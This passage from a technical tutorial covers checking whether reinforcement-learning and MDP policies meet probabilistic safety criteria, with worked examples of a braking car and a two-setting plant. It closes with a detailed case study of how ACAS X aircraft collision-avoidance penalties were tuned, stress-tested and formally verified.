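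where $T^{\pi}$ contains the probabilities in the table. A cool car overheats within two steps with probability 0.5% and within 100 steps with probability 39.1%. For a warm car, the 100-step figure is 39.7%. The average of 201 steps would mislead operators who need 100 safe ones.

If the car drives slowly whether the engine is cool or warm, a cool engine stays cool and never overheats. A warm engine overheats with probability $h$, where $h = 0.01 + 0.495\,h$, so $h$ is about 2%. This policy meets a 5% limit from both starting states. It meets a 1% limit only from a cool start, and no other policy has a lower risk from a warm start.

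Larger models need software. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe PRISM, a probabilistic model checker that accepts criteria as short queries:

```
P=? [ F<=100 "overheated" ]
P<=0.05 [ F<=100 "overheated" ]
R{"warm"}=? [ C<=100 ]
```

The first query returns the probability of overheating within 100 steps, and the second returns whether that probability is at most 5%. The third returns the expected number of warm steps among the first 100, if the designer has defined a tally called "warm" that adds 1 for each warm step. PRISM also handles nested conditions, such as "every alarm eventually leads to a shutdown", by first turning the condition into an automaton and combining that with the model. The computation grows polynomially with the size of the model, but for nested conditions it can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

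### States wrongly risked and states wrongly given up

Operators often use the intended safe region as a rule for supervising the controller. They leave it running inside the region and intervene outside, for example by shutting the plant down. Comparing the region with the states from which the policy meets the criterion reveals two kinds of error:

| | Policy meets the criterion | Policy fails the criterion |
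|---|---|---|
| State inside the region | Correctly left running | Wrongly risked |
| State outside the region | Wrongly given up | Correctly stopped |

The braking car can produce both. With perfect brakes, a reward equal to the car's speed and a discount factor of 0.9, the optimal policy is safe whenever the crash penalty is above 3.6. The first three rows below use penalties above and below 3.6. In the last two rows, the brakes slip one time in ten and the policy brakes whenever the car is moving, which is the safest policy possible.

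| Policy | Criterion | Region in use | Wrongly risked | Wrongly given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal for a penalty of 3 | Never crash | 22 viable states | 16 | 0 |
| Optimal for a penalty of 3.5 | Never crash | 22 viable states | 1 | 0 |
| Optimal for a penalty of 4 | Never crash | 22 viable states | 0 | 0 |
| Always brake | 99% chance of never crashing | The same 22 states | 7 | 0 |
| Always brake | 99% chance of never crashing | 8 states at speed 0 | 0 | 7 |

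With a penalty of 3.5, the policy's only mistake is to accelerate at distance 8 and speed 2, which takes the car to the lost state at distance 6. With a penalty of 3, it also accelerates at distance 4 and speed 1, and most approaches to the obstacle end in a crash. A small change in the penalty can therefore greatly change the region, and checking one or two typical starting states would be a poor test.

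To find the cause of a wrongly risked state, the reviewer can compute the highest probability of safety that any policy achieves from it. In the first two rows this probability is 1, so the reward is wrong. In the fourth row no policy reaches 99% from the seven states. The region is wrong there because it was computed for brakes that never slip, and no penalty will help. The last row shows the opposite mistake. Operators who trust the car only when it is standing still will stop it in seven states it could handle.

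### Reading the safe region from the value function

A designer who has solved an MDP with a failure penalty may be able to recover the viable region from the value function. A large enough penalty gives lost states lower values than viable ones. Massiani and colleagues prove that there is then a cut-off $\alpha$ for which the viable states are exactly those with $V(s) \ge \alpha$.

In a model with discrete steps, this simple test is valid if the lowest value that any viable state can have under safe control is higher than the value of every lost state. A safe optimal policy does not guarantee this. With a penalty of 4, the braking car never crashes from a viable state. Yet the lost state at distance 6 and speed 3 has a value of 4.3, because the car earns rewards for speed on its way to the crash, while the viable state at distance 1 and speed 0 has a value of 0. No cut-off can classify both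 states correctly unless the penalty exceeds 9.9. With a penalty of 10, the highest value of any lost state is −0.06, and a cut-off of 0 selects all 22 viable states and no others.

Conversely, the value test can identify the safe region correctly even when the optimal policy leaves it. Suppose a plant receives no reward inside its limits and a single reward of 100 for leaving them, followed by a failure with a penalty of 5. The lost state has a value of −5 and the viable state has a positive value, so a cut-off of 0 separates them correctly. The optimal policy still leaves the limits to collect the reward, so the reviewer has to check the policy separately.

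Massiani and colleagues remove every reward except the failure penalty, so that they can choose the cut-off without first knowing the region it is supposed to identify. Viable states then have a value of exactly 0, and lost states have a negative value. For the braking car with a penalty of 1, a lost state that can delay the crash for $k$ steps has a value of $-0.9^k$, so the values also give the time to failure.

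Other rewards make the cut-off harder to choose. When the simulated satellite earned rewards only for being near the right altitude, a cut-off of 0 still worked once the penalty was large enough, as did any value down to −0.004. When it had negative rewards for speed and thrust instead, only cut-offs between −4.54 and −4.53 worked. A cut-off of 0 would have selected just part of the viable region, and the satellite might have been unable to stay in that part. These intervals are narrow because discounting shrinks the effect of distant failures on the value. At the satellite's discount factor of 0.6, a penalty of 1 that is ten steps away changes the value by only 0.006, so a solver that stops with an error of 0.01 could put states on the wrong side of the cut-off.

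### Policies that tie for the optimum

A solver returns one optimal policy, but other policies may have the same return and a different failure rate. Which one the solver picks can depend on the order in which the actions are listed.

The reviewer can test them all at once by keeping, in each state, every action that attains the maximum in the Bellman equation and deleting the rest. With a discount factor below 1, a policy is optimal from every state exactly when it uses only these actions. The smaller MDP therefore contains every such policy, including those that randomise or use memory. PRISM can then answer two queries about it:

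```
Pmax=? [ F<=100 "failed" ]
Pmin=? [ F<=100 "failed" ]
```

If the first answer is within the limit, every optimal policy is acceptable. If only the second is, an optimal policy can be safe, but the reward does not guarantee it. For the two-setting plant with a penalty of 81 and a discount factor of 0.95, the answers are 63% and 0. For the hydroelectric dam, checking the lowest expected output would have shown that an optimal policy can leave the turbine off.

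Near-ties matter too, because solvers stop before they reach the exact values. If the plant's penalty is 82, pushing for one step and then running carefully is worth 0.01 less than running carefully throughout, so a solver with a larger error may choose to push. The reviewer should therefore keep every action whose value is within the solver's error of the best value. For the plant, this brings back the 63%, which is a good reason to raise the penalty well above the threshold.

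### Testing by simulation

Some models have too many states for exact calculation, but a computer can still run them. If a policy fails in a share $q$ of runs, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent runs is $(1-q)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below $q$, a tester needs enough clean runs to bring this chance down to 5%:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)}$$

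The last column below gives the number of runs for a test that allows one failure.

| Claimed limit | Runs with no failure | Runs with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

The tester has to choose the number of runs and permitted failures in advance. Someone who plans 2,995 runs, sees a failure and extends the test to 4,742 gets two chances to pass, so the confidence is lower than 95%. Good policies can also fail the test. A policy with a true failure probability of 0.02%, one fifth of the 0.1% limit, has a 45% chance of at least one failure in 2,995 runs.

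Plain simulation is impractical for checking very low probability limits. In an example from Teichteil-Königsbuch, the designers of a nuclear plant want the probability that one reactor fails within a set period while two others are still working to be below one in a billion. Showing this by simulation would take three billion runs without such a failure, whereas an exact calculation takes no more work when the probability is small.

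The claim also covers only the starting states that the tester samples. Suppose the braking car has a crash penalty of 3.5, which leaves one state where the policy wrongly risks a crash. If every test run starts with the car at rest, the car never reaches that state, so even a million runs will produce no crash. If the tester draws the starting state at random from the 22 viable ones, 59 runs have a 94% chance of finding the fault.

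Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026), in *SMC-ES*, build such tests into the search for a policy. They use statistical model checking, which tests a requirement on randomly sampled runs. A scenario consists of a starting state and a sequence of disturbances, and the method works as follows:

1. It starts with a small set of scenarios.
2. It searches for a neural-network policy that satisfies every safety constraint in these scenarios and has the highest worst-case return. The search makes random changes to the network's weights and moves in the direction that helps.
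3. It tests the policy on new random scenarios. If the policy passes, the method stops. If not, it adds the failed scenarios to the set and returns to step 2.

In Curcio and colleagues' experiments, a policy passed if the test showed with 99% confidence that the policy would break a constraint or fall short of a stated minimum return in at most 1% of scenarios. They first applied the safety part of this test to 25 published policies for four simulated robots. The training reward for these robots includes a bonus for staying in a healthy state, such as not falling over. Nineteen of the policies failed. For their own method, they removed the bonus from the reward and made staying healthy a constraint.

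The policies from Curcio and colleagues passed in all four tasks. The humanoid policy had a verified minimum return of 12,240, higher than the average returns they collected from earlier work. They also tested six tasks in which the reward encouraged speed but a constraint limited it. Their method passed in all six, while eight constrained learning algorithms averaged zero violations in only two of 48 combinations of algorithm and task. Curcio and colleagues acknowledge that these algorithms do not aim for zero violations. The humanoid task took 16.6 hours on up to 1,000 processors, or about 10,900 hours of processor time, compared with 5 to 20 hours on one graphics card for standard methods.

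They write that their humanoid never falls, whatever its initial state, but the test allows failure in up to one scenario in a hundred. The proof also has a gap, because it covers only one test, while the method may test many candidates. Each unsafe candidate has up to a 1% chance of passing by luck, so testing ten of them could raise the chance of accepting an unsafe policy to nearly 10%. A stricter test for each candidate would fix this with relatively few extra runs. With a 1% limit on the failure rate, raising the confidence from 99% to 99.9% raises the number of failure-free runs required from 459 to 688.

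### Policies that survive errors in the model

Exact calculation and simulation both describe the model, and the real machine may differ, so a simple check is to repeat the evaluation with other plausible models. With a penalty of 95 and a clock, the two-setting plant pushes in its last five steps and has a 4.9% chance of failure, just within its 5% limit. If the true risk of a push is above 1.02% instead of 1%, the policy breaks the limit. An operator who thinks the risk could be as high as 1.5% should allow only three pushes, which meets the limit for any risk up to 1.7%. This change reduces the expected output from 104.8 to 102.9.

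The plant's riskiest plausible model is obvious, but in most systems a policy that helps in one model hurts in another. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking*, look for a single policy whose value reaches a threshold in every model of a finite set, without the policy observing which model it is in. One program proposes part of a policy, such as the actions for a few states, and a probabilistic model checker computes the best value that any completion could have. If that value is below the threshold, the method discards all the completions. Once it has a complete policy, it searches for a model in which the policy fails and uses that model to rule out further candidates.

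The designer can also require the policy to be a small decision tree, which a reviewer can read. Heck and colleagues tested this on 112 problems with a limit of 30 minutes each. Their method solved 77, by finding a suitable tree or proving that none existed, while a general-purpose solver solved 24. On 82 problems that required robustness but not a tree, their method and an extended version of an existing tool solved 43 each, including 16 that the other didn't.

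One solution shows the limits of robustness. An agent has to collect four rocks on a six-by-six grid without knowing where they are, and it slips to the left of its direction of travel 10% of the time. The method found a five-node tree that makes the agent spiral through the grid until it has visited every cell, wherever the rocks are. The spiral depends on the slipping, so the agent would probably miss some of the rocks on a surface with better grip, which the set of models did not include.

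### The smallest change that repairs a reward

If the checks trace the problem to the reward, the designer has to change it. Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, look for the smallest change that works. The designer lists the admissible actions in each state, which could be the safe actions from the viability algorithm. A policy is admissible if it takes only these actions in every state that it visits. With $R_0$ for the original reward, the problem is

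$$\min_{R}\;\max_{\pi \in \mathrm{Opt}_\varepsilon(R)} \;\|R_0 - R\|_2 - \lambda\,\rho_0(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{Opt}_\varepsilon(R) \subseteq \text{admissible policies}$$

- $\|R_0 - R\|_2$ is the size of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the individual rewards.
- $\rho_0(\pi)$ is the policy's return under the original reward, multiplied by $1-\gamma$.
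- $\lambda$ sets how much this return counts relative to the size of the change.
- $\mathrm{Opt}_\varepsilon(R)$ contains every deterministic policy whose return under the new reward, multiplied by $1-\gamma$, is less than $\varepsilon$ below the best.

The constraint requires all tied and nearly tied policies to be admissible. Taking the maximum means assuming that the solver will pick the worst of them.

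The two-setting plant can be solved by hand when a crew restarts it immediately after a failure. With a penalty of 50, a push earns $2 - 0.01 \times 50 = 1.5$ per step on average and a careful step earns 1. If only careful running is admissible and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the smallest change lowers the reward for pushing to 1.2 and raises the reward for careful running to 1.3, a change of size 0.42. Changing only the penalty would mean raising it to 110, a change of size 0.6. But the smaller change oddly makes a unit of output worth 1.3 in the careful setting and less when pushing. If the original numbers were real prices, an engineer would probably prefer to change the penalty alone.

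Actions in this plant don't affect the next state, and Banihashem and colleagues give an explicit formula for such systems. In general, finding the smallest change to the reward is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm solves it quickly in every case. The hard part is choosing which admissible policy the new reward should favour, because the number of admissible policies can grow exponentially with the number of states. Unless P equals NP, no fast algorithm can even guarantee a change within a factor of about $\sqrt{|S|\,|A|}$ of the smallest, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. If the designer has already chosen the policy, a good approximation is easy to compute.

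Banihashem and colleagues therefore use a local search. It starts with the admissible policy that has the highest original return and computes the reward change needed to make that policy optimal. It then forbids one of the policy's actions, finds the best remaining admissible policy, and keeps the new policy if it gives a better result. The search stops when no step improves the result.

They tested it on three small grids with a discount factor of 0.9, $\lambda = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The scores below are values of the objective, so lower is better.

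| Grid | Inadmissible actions | Score for the best admissible policy | Score after local search | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | Moving to the cliff edge | 1.59 | 1.59 | Takes a longer, safe route to the goal |
| Tampering | A move that an attacker could redirect | 14.96 | 3.82 | Goes to a goal worth 5 instead of one worth 10 |
| Lawn | Stepping on the grass | 9.46 | 7.92 | Goes to a different goal with a lower total reward |

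In two of the three grids, the search accepted a policy with a lower return under the original reward because making it optimal took a smaller change to the reward. This makes sense if each change costs money, for instance when the designer pays someone else to behave differently. For an engineer editing a file, the size of the change hardly matters, so a large $\lambda$ would be more suitable.

An engineer who has a list of admissible actions can delete the others and solve the MDP again to get the best admissible policy. A repaired reward is more useful if it is for someone whose solver cannot delete actions, or if the designer wants it to keep some margin. The repaired reward's guarantee holds only for the model used to derive it.

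### Adjusting a penalty by solving and checking

Designers more often repair a reward by changing one penalty and solving again. If they can compute the criterion exactly, bisection makes this fast. For the two-setting plant with a clock and a 5% limit on failure within 100 steps, a search between 0 and 100 goes as follows:

| Attempt | Penalty | Chance of failure | Next change |
|---|---|---|---|
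| 1 | 50 | 33.8% | raise |
| 2 | 75 | 20.6% | raise |
| 3 | 87.5 | 11.4% | raise |
| 4 | 93.75 | 6.8% | raise |
| 5 | 96.875 | 3.9% | lower |
| 6 | 95.3125 | 4.9% | stop |

Bisection works because raising the penalty never makes the optimal policy riskier. Before an increase, the optimal policy has at least as high a return as any riskier policy. The increase lowers the riskier policy's return by more, so the original policy is still better. This is guaranteed only if the penalty applies to the same risk that the designer is checking. If the solver discounts the penalty but the criterion counts all failures within 100 steps equally, raising the penalty can sometimes increase the measured risk.

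After each change, the designer has to check every criterion, including output, because a penalty that passes every safety check may keep the car with unreliable brakes from moving at all.

Repairing a reward with several weights requires more information than one failure rate. The designer can take a run from the unsafe optimal policy, add the judgement that a safe run is better, find weights that fit all the judgements so far and solve again. Each round rules out one way of earning more reward by being unsafe, but many others may remain. For the plant that doubles its output outside its limits, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a penalty of 1,000, the solver finds a policy that fails after 50 steps. Ruling it out requires a penalty above 1,920. If a smaller departure from the limits delays failure to 60 steps, the next policy will use it, and the penalty must exceed about 5,500. The threshold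 is about 15,900 for 70 steps and 45,800 for 80. It nearly triples with every ten extra steps, so the process never ends if the delay has no upper bound.

### When the requirement should leave the reward

Teichteil-Königsbuch objects to this whole way of working. Designers optimize a policy, check it, "magically" modify the MDP when the check fails and start again, although there is no easy way to know which modification will work. Bisection answers the objection for a single penalty and a criterion that responds smoothly to it. In other cases, the way the loop fails indicates what to do:

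| What happens | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Even the safest policy breaks the limit | The requirement is impossible for this machine | Change the requirement or the machine |
| The risk jumps from far above the limit to far below it | The best permitted policy has to randomise or keep track of time | Add a clock, or give the solver the limit as a constraint |
| Each higher penalty leads to a slower failure | The penalty comes too long after the decision that causes the failure | Penalize the first lost state, or forbid unsafe actions |
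| Correcting one criterion breaks another | Their relative weights do not express the operators' priorities | Make the more important criterion a constraint |
| The penalty needs resetting whenever another reward or the discount factor changes | Safety depends on numbers that people change for other reasons | Forbid unsafe actions, or use a shield |

The two-setting plant without a clock shows the second pattern. Bisection converges to a penalty of 81, where the risk jumps from 63% to 0, so it never finds a policy near the 5% limit. In each of the last four rows, a designer who has tried several penalties should stop tuning and consider moving the requirement out of the reward.

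Teichteil-Königsbuch proposes maximising the ordinary reward subject to the path requirements, which are given to the solver directly as limits on the probability of reaching certain states. The reward can then stay as it is, and the resulting policy may be randomised. The problem is harder to solve than a standard constrained MDP, which takes one linear program, because the constraints use undiscounted probabilities while the return is discounted. The method therefore solves a series of linear programs in which a discounted approximation of each probability approaches the true value. It covers only requirements without a deadline, so a limit on failures within 100 steps would again need a clock in the state.

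## A full case: tuning penalties for aircraft collision avoidance

Large airliners carry a system that warns the pilots of an impending collision and advises them to climb, descend or level off. The current system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), projects the paths of both aircraft forward in straight lines and applies many hand-written rules. The rules interact, which makes them hard to change. Version 7.1 took nearly six years to develop and validate, even though it made only a few changes.

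In 2009, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began formal research on a successor called ACAS X. Its advice comes from solving an MDP, so its engineers adjust models and penalties instead of rules. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes 15 months of this work at MIT Lincoln Laboratory.

### States, advisories and penalties

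The event to prevent is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, put the chance that such an event is an actual collision below one in ten. They also describe the MDP. For advice on climbing and descending, each state has five entries:

- the difference in altitude between the two aircraft
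- the vertical speed of the aircraft that carries the system
- the vertical speed of the other aircraft, called the intruder
- the previous advisory
- the time $\tau$ until the aircraft lose their horizontal separation

Compressing the whole horizontal situation into $\tau$ keeps the model small enough to solve. Each action is either an advisory, ranging from "do not climb" to "climb at 2,500 feet per minute", or no advisory. In the model, the intruder accelerates up or down at random, and the pilot starts following an advisory after a random delay.

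A near mid-air collision has a large penalty. Issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory has a small one, and ending an alert earns a small reward. Dynamic programming works backwards from $\tau = 0$ to find the value of every advisory in every state. The aircraft carries a table of these values. Once a second, the system estimates the current state as a set of weighted possibilities, averages each advisory's values over them and picks the advisory with the best average.

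Katz and colleagues show the optimal policy for a simplified version with three actions: climb, descend and no advisory. The policy gives no advisory when a collision is so close that neither climbing nor descending can prevent it. In these lost states, an alert would add its own penalty without avoiding the larger collision penalty. A designer who wanted the pilots to try anyway would have to reward a wider miss. The policy also waits if both aircraft are level at nearly the same altitude and still have time, because it may soon become clear which will pass above the other.

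Some requirements are handled outside the MDP. Near the ground, for example, the system looks up the values of descend advisories in a table and then adds a penalty to them. If two equipped aircraft meet, the one with the lower transponder address chooses first and sends the other a message such as "do not climb". The other aircraft's system then rules out incompatible advisories by adding a large penalty to them. But dynamic programming computed the table as if those advisories were available, which is the usual drawback of overriding a policy afterwards.

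### Nine versions in fifteen months

Holland and colleagues judged each version by measures that do not mention the penalties. The main safety measure is the risk ratio:

$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{P(\text{near mid-air collision with the system})}{P(\text{near mid-air collision without it})}$$

Some measures cover disruption to normal traffic, such as the number of alerts in encounters that were never dangerous. Others cover whether pilots will trust the advice. Pilots find reversals confusing and are reluctant to climb towards an aircraft above them or descend towards one below, even when crossing its altitude is the safest choice. The engineers required ACAS X to do at least as well as TCAS on every measure.

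The designers first optimized the system for safety and fewer alerts. The first version beat TCAS on both, but pilots would probably have rejected it. In one simulated encounter, it reversed its advice ten times in 21 seconds and still did not resolve the conflict. The next table compares the first and last versions with TCAS. Where the table gives two figures, Holland and colleagues report both.

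| Measure | First version | Ninth version |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | Substantially lower | 59% lower |
| All alerts | Fewer | 50% or 59% fewer |
| Advisories to climb or descend | More | 28% fewer |
| Reversals | Nearly five times as many | 65% or 68% fewer |
| Altitude crossings | 54% more | 53% fewer |

The first version gave fewer alerts than TCAS, but more of them told pilots to climb or descend when a milder advisory would have been enough. This happened because its penalties did not include the difference between the advised vertical speed and the current one. The engineers added a penalty that grew with this difference and raised the general penalty for an alert. Later versions replaced many climb and descend advisories with advice to level off, which pilots often intend to do anyway.

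Repeated reversals needed a different solution because a fixed penalty is the same for the tenth reversal as for the first, although ten in a row are far worse for a pilot than ten spread over many flights. The engineers raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty infinite for every further reversal in the same encounter. An infinite penalty works here because the system can always keep its current direction. It would not work for near mid-air collisions, which no policy can rule out.

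The ninth version had a risk ratio of 1.48%, compared with 3.60% for TCAS, and caused half as many near mid-air collisions. It did worse on one measure, strengthening its advisories 6% more often than TCAS, because ACAS X starts with the mildest advisory that it predicts will be safe. TCAS tends to start with a strong advisory and weaken it later. In the recorded encounters, TCAS weakened a climb or descend advisory to a level-off more than 9,200 times, compared with 14 times for ACAS X.

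### Parallel runways

More than 80% of TCAS alerts in the United States occur during normal operations. About half occur when aircraft pass 500 feet apart vertically and the pilots keep their distance by sight. When two level aircraft approach head-on with this separation, TCAS always gives an alert and the ninth version of ACAS X never does. Across all recorded encounters of this type, changing the general penalties cut alerts by 67% compared with TCAS.

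Approaches to parallel runways, which account for another 12% of TCAS alerts, needed their own penalties. The engineers computed a separate table for closely spaced approaches, in a variant called ACAS Xo. The crew selects the aircraft on the neighbouring approach, and the system uses the separate table for that aircraft and the general table for all other traffic.

A likely reason one table could not serve both purposes is that the state contains the difference in altitude but very little about the horizontal situation. It does not record whether two aircraft are lining up with different runways. If a normal approach and a dangerous convergence have the same state, a policy has to treat them alike, whatever the penalties. Raising the penalty for alerts everywhere would reduce alerts during normal approaches but delay warnings that pilots need elsewhere. Letting the crew select an aircraft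 adds the missing information.

### The tuning loop

Each round of tuning follows the same steps:

1. Analysts choose the measures and rank the faults they most want to correct.
2. Dynamic programming turns the current penalties into a table.
3. A simulator runs the table through recorded and randomly generated encounters and scores the results.
4. Engineers choose new penalties by hand, or a surrogate model proposes them.
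5. Analysts examine individual encounters and revise the objective. If no existing penalty controls a fault, they add a new one.

A surrogate model is a quick approximation, fitted to the penalties tried so far, that predicts the scores of untried ones. It saves time because the full simulations take a lot of computation. Holland and colleagues could make changes by hand or by automated optimization, and planned to automate more of the process. The objective also has to reflect what regulators, manufacturers and pilots' associations want. Katz and colleagues mention methods that infer the preferred balance between safety and disruption from these groups' answers, so nobody has to state it as a number.

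Cone, Owen and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System*, give the details of such a loop for a neural network that learns by trial and error. It can combine a turn with a climb or descent, which would need an impractically large table. They fixed the penalty for a near mid-air collision at 1 and tuned three others, for alerting, reversing and ending an alert. Their targets were the results of ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. If $R$ is a measure divided by its target, its score is $(R^2-1)/2$, and the objective to minimize is

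$$V = 0.05\,S_{\text{collision}} + 0.80\,S_{\text{alert}} + 0.15\,S_{\text{reversal}}$$

Like any reward, this objective implies exchange rates. Starting from the targets, doubling the alert rate adds 1.2 to $V$, as does multiplying the rate of near mid-air collisions by seven. Once a policy meets all its targets, preventing every remaining near mid-air collision would improve $V$ by only 0.025, which a 3% rise in alerts would cancel. Cone and colleagues adjusted the weights as they went along and settled on these because many networks reduced collisions by giving an alert in almost every encounter. The weights helped steer the search away from such networks, but they would make a poor safety specification.

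The surrogate model picks the penalties $x$ with the largest expected improvement on the best score so far:

$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = E\bigl[\max(V_{\text{best}} - V(x),\,0)\bigr]$$

Suppose the best score so far is 1.5, where lower is better. A candidate with an almost certain score of 1.4 has an expected improvement of 0.1. One with a predicted score of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has an expected improvement of about 0.15, so the search tries it first. This rule encourages exploration, but it caused trouble here because training was unstable. Cone and colleagues trained three networks for each set of penalties and kept the best one. For one set, the three networks gave alerts in 19%, 32% and 92% of encounters. This variation led the search to explore further, so the researchers overrode some of its choices by hand.

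After 147 rounds, they compared the tuned network with the original one and with ACAS Xu:

| System | Near mid-air collisions | Alerts | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with original penalties | 0.62% | 16.0% | 1.87% |
| Network with tuned penalties | 0.24% | 21.6% | 0.47% |
| ACAS Xu | 0.10% | 19.5% | 0.29% |

Tuning lowered the alert penalty from 0.01 to 0.0007 per step. Ignoring discounting, an advisory lasting 20 steps previously had to reduce the risk of a near mid-air collision by 20 percentage points to be worthwhile, and with the new penalty it has to reduce it by only 1.4 points. The tuned network was much safer than the original, but it still had more than twice as many near mid-air collisions as ACAS Xu.

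### Searching for likely failures

A system that performs well on average may still have dangerous weaknesses. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues look for them by solving another decision problem. The search controls the random parts of a simulated encounter, such as how the pilots fly before they receive advice. Its reward includes a bonus for causing a near mid-air collision and a penalty for a wide miss. The reward is also higher for likely events than for unlikely ones, which favours plausible failures.

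Researchers ran the search on prototypes of ACAS X. It found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 between three. The researchers chose dangerous starting positions and the search then looked for near-collisions, so these are not failure rates. Ordinary random simulation with the same computing time found none in the two-aircraft encounters.

Several failures in two-aircraft encounters began when the aircraft crossed altitudes during the five seconds before a pilot responded. The advice to climb was sensible when the system gave it, but by the time the pilot acted, the aircraft was below the intruder. In other cases, one aircraft suddenly manoeuvred towards the other just before they passed. Earlier alerts could prevent some of these events but would also mean more alerts in harmless encounters.

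The three-aircraft tests revealed a fault that changing the penalties could not fix. Aircraft coordinate in pairs, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages and the same advice, so none gained any vertical separation. The developers already knew about the problem and were working on it for both ACAS X and TCAS.

Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters in which one system failed and the other did not. From 2,700 starting situations for each comparison, they found 28 near mid-air collisions that occurred only with ACAS X, arising from 10 of the situations, and 39 that occurred only with TCAS, arising from 22. Some of the ACAS X failures involved an aircraft that was turning while it climbed or descended very fast. TCAS resolved one of these by giving advice earlier. Alerting late helps ACAS X avoid disturbing pilots unnecessarily, but it leaves less time to respond in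 such encounters.

### Comparing the table with proofs

In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) checked the table without using probabilities. For each advisory, they used a theorem prover to establish a region from which following the advisory is certain to prevent a near mid-air collision. They then compared these regions with the table's advice.

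Suppose two aircraft are level at the same altitude and the system tells one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The pilot responds after five seconds and accelerates upwards at a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity, about 8 feet per second squared. Once the aircraft has reached the advised speed, its height gain $t$ seconds after the response began is

$$25t - \frac{25^2}{2 \times 8.05} \approx 25t - 39 \text{ feet}$$

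The aircraft takes about 5.6 seconds to gain 100 feet, and has done so about 10.6 seconds after the advisory. If the intruder will be within 500 feet horizontally before then, the minimum response to this advisory is not enough.

Some advisories would be unsafe if the pilot followed them forever but are acceptable because the system can correct them later. Jeannin and colleagues therefore proved a second set of regions correct, from which a later advisory can still keep the aircraft apart. They compared both sets with the table at 648 billion combinations of state values, which took 480 processor cores about eight days. They counted a state as a counterexample if the table's advisory failed the safety condition and another advisory satisfied it. This resembles the test for a wrongly risked state, where the reviewer asks whether any other policy would have been safe.

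Jeannin and colleagues found conflicts between their theorems and the advice of the version they tested, and they found further unexpected behaviour when they allowed for later corrections. Not every conflict is dangerous, because the theorems' conditions are sufficient for safety but not necessary. An optimal policy can also accept a small risk to avoid an alert. The developers therefore have to decide whether each conflict is a fault or an intended trade-off.

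The proofs assume that the intruder keeps the same course and vertical speed, and the comparison assumes perfect sensors. The comparison also covers only the points stored in the table, not the values that the system interpolates between them. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) relax the first assumption by treating the encounter as a game against an intruder that can manoeuvre. They prove conditions under which the pilot can always avoid a near mid-air collision. Their proofs still limit how sharply the intruder can manoeuvre, since no strategy is certain to escape a more agile aircraft.

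### Tuning and testing on the same encounters

Holland and colleagues used the same kinds of simulated encounters to find faults and to measure the final result. Cone and colleagues tuned on 50,000 encounters, chose the best of many networks, and used the same encounters for their final comparison. Both procedures can overstate performance, because the selected penalties may suit peculiarities of the test encounters and because an error in the encounter model affects both the tuning and the test.

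Later results give some idea of how much the figures depend on the data. Lee and colleagues reproduce FAA figures from 2018 for a later version of ACAS X:

| Measure | Encounters | Reduction compared with TCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Near mid-air collisions | 6.0 million from a model of US airspace | 20% |
| Near mid-air collisions | 75 million from a second set | 17% |
| Near mid-air collisions | 100,000 from a third set | 54% |
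| Alerts | 293,000 recorded | 52% |
| Altitude crossings | 293,000 recorded | 51% |
| Reversals | 293,000 recorded | 46% |

The reductions in alerts and crossings are close to those of 2013, but the safety benefit on the two largest sets is much smaller than the 59% reported earlier. The system had changed and the encounters differ, so this does not prove that the earlier figure resulted from overfitting. But anyone who quotes a single percentage for the safety benefit should say which encounters it comes from.

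Another weakness of the recorded encounters is that they probably include only those that triggered TCAS, because they come from a programme that monitors TCAS advisories. Such a collection shows many alerts that ACAS X avoids but few that it adds. Holland and colleagues found no new areas of frequent alerts around New York, but this data could easily miss them.

The objection has good answers. Engineers adjusted only a few penalties and tested them on millions of encounters, which left little room to overfit to a particular sample. Dynamic programming used a simpler model of aircraft motion than the simulator did, so the solver could not exploit the simulator's details directly. Holland and colleagues also checked safety with a European encounter model. The stress tests targeted rare failures that have little effect on averages, and the proofs did not depend on how often each encounter occurs.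 These answers are weaker for the learned system, whose final comparison used no new encounters.

### Flight tests and approval

Real flights provided a more independent check. Katz and colleagues report that the developers of ACAS Xa, the version meant to replace TCAS, flew 279 scripted encounters in two major test campaigns and used the data to correct both the simulator and the system. A nine-month evaluation in normal operations on routes across the United States then showed that the logic for the initial traffic warnings and the software for tracking other aircraft needed changes that simulation had not identified.

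Regulators, manufacturers, airlines and unions of pilots and air traffic controllers helped write the technical standard for ACAS X, and other groups evaluated the system independently. RTCA, the US standards organization, accepted ACAS X in September 2018. The standard includes the logic as computer code, so manufacturers do not have to interpret a description of it. Each manufacturer must then show aviation authorities that its equipment and installation comply.

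Flight experience can confirm the alert rate fairly quickly, but not the collision rate. Katz and colleagues put the current rate for passenger and cargo jets at about one mid-air collision in 650 million flight hours. Showing with 95% confidence that a new system had a lower rate would take nearly two billion hours without a collision. The world's jets now fly 75 million hours a year, so this would take about 26 years. The estimate of the safety benefit therefore has to come largely from simulation.

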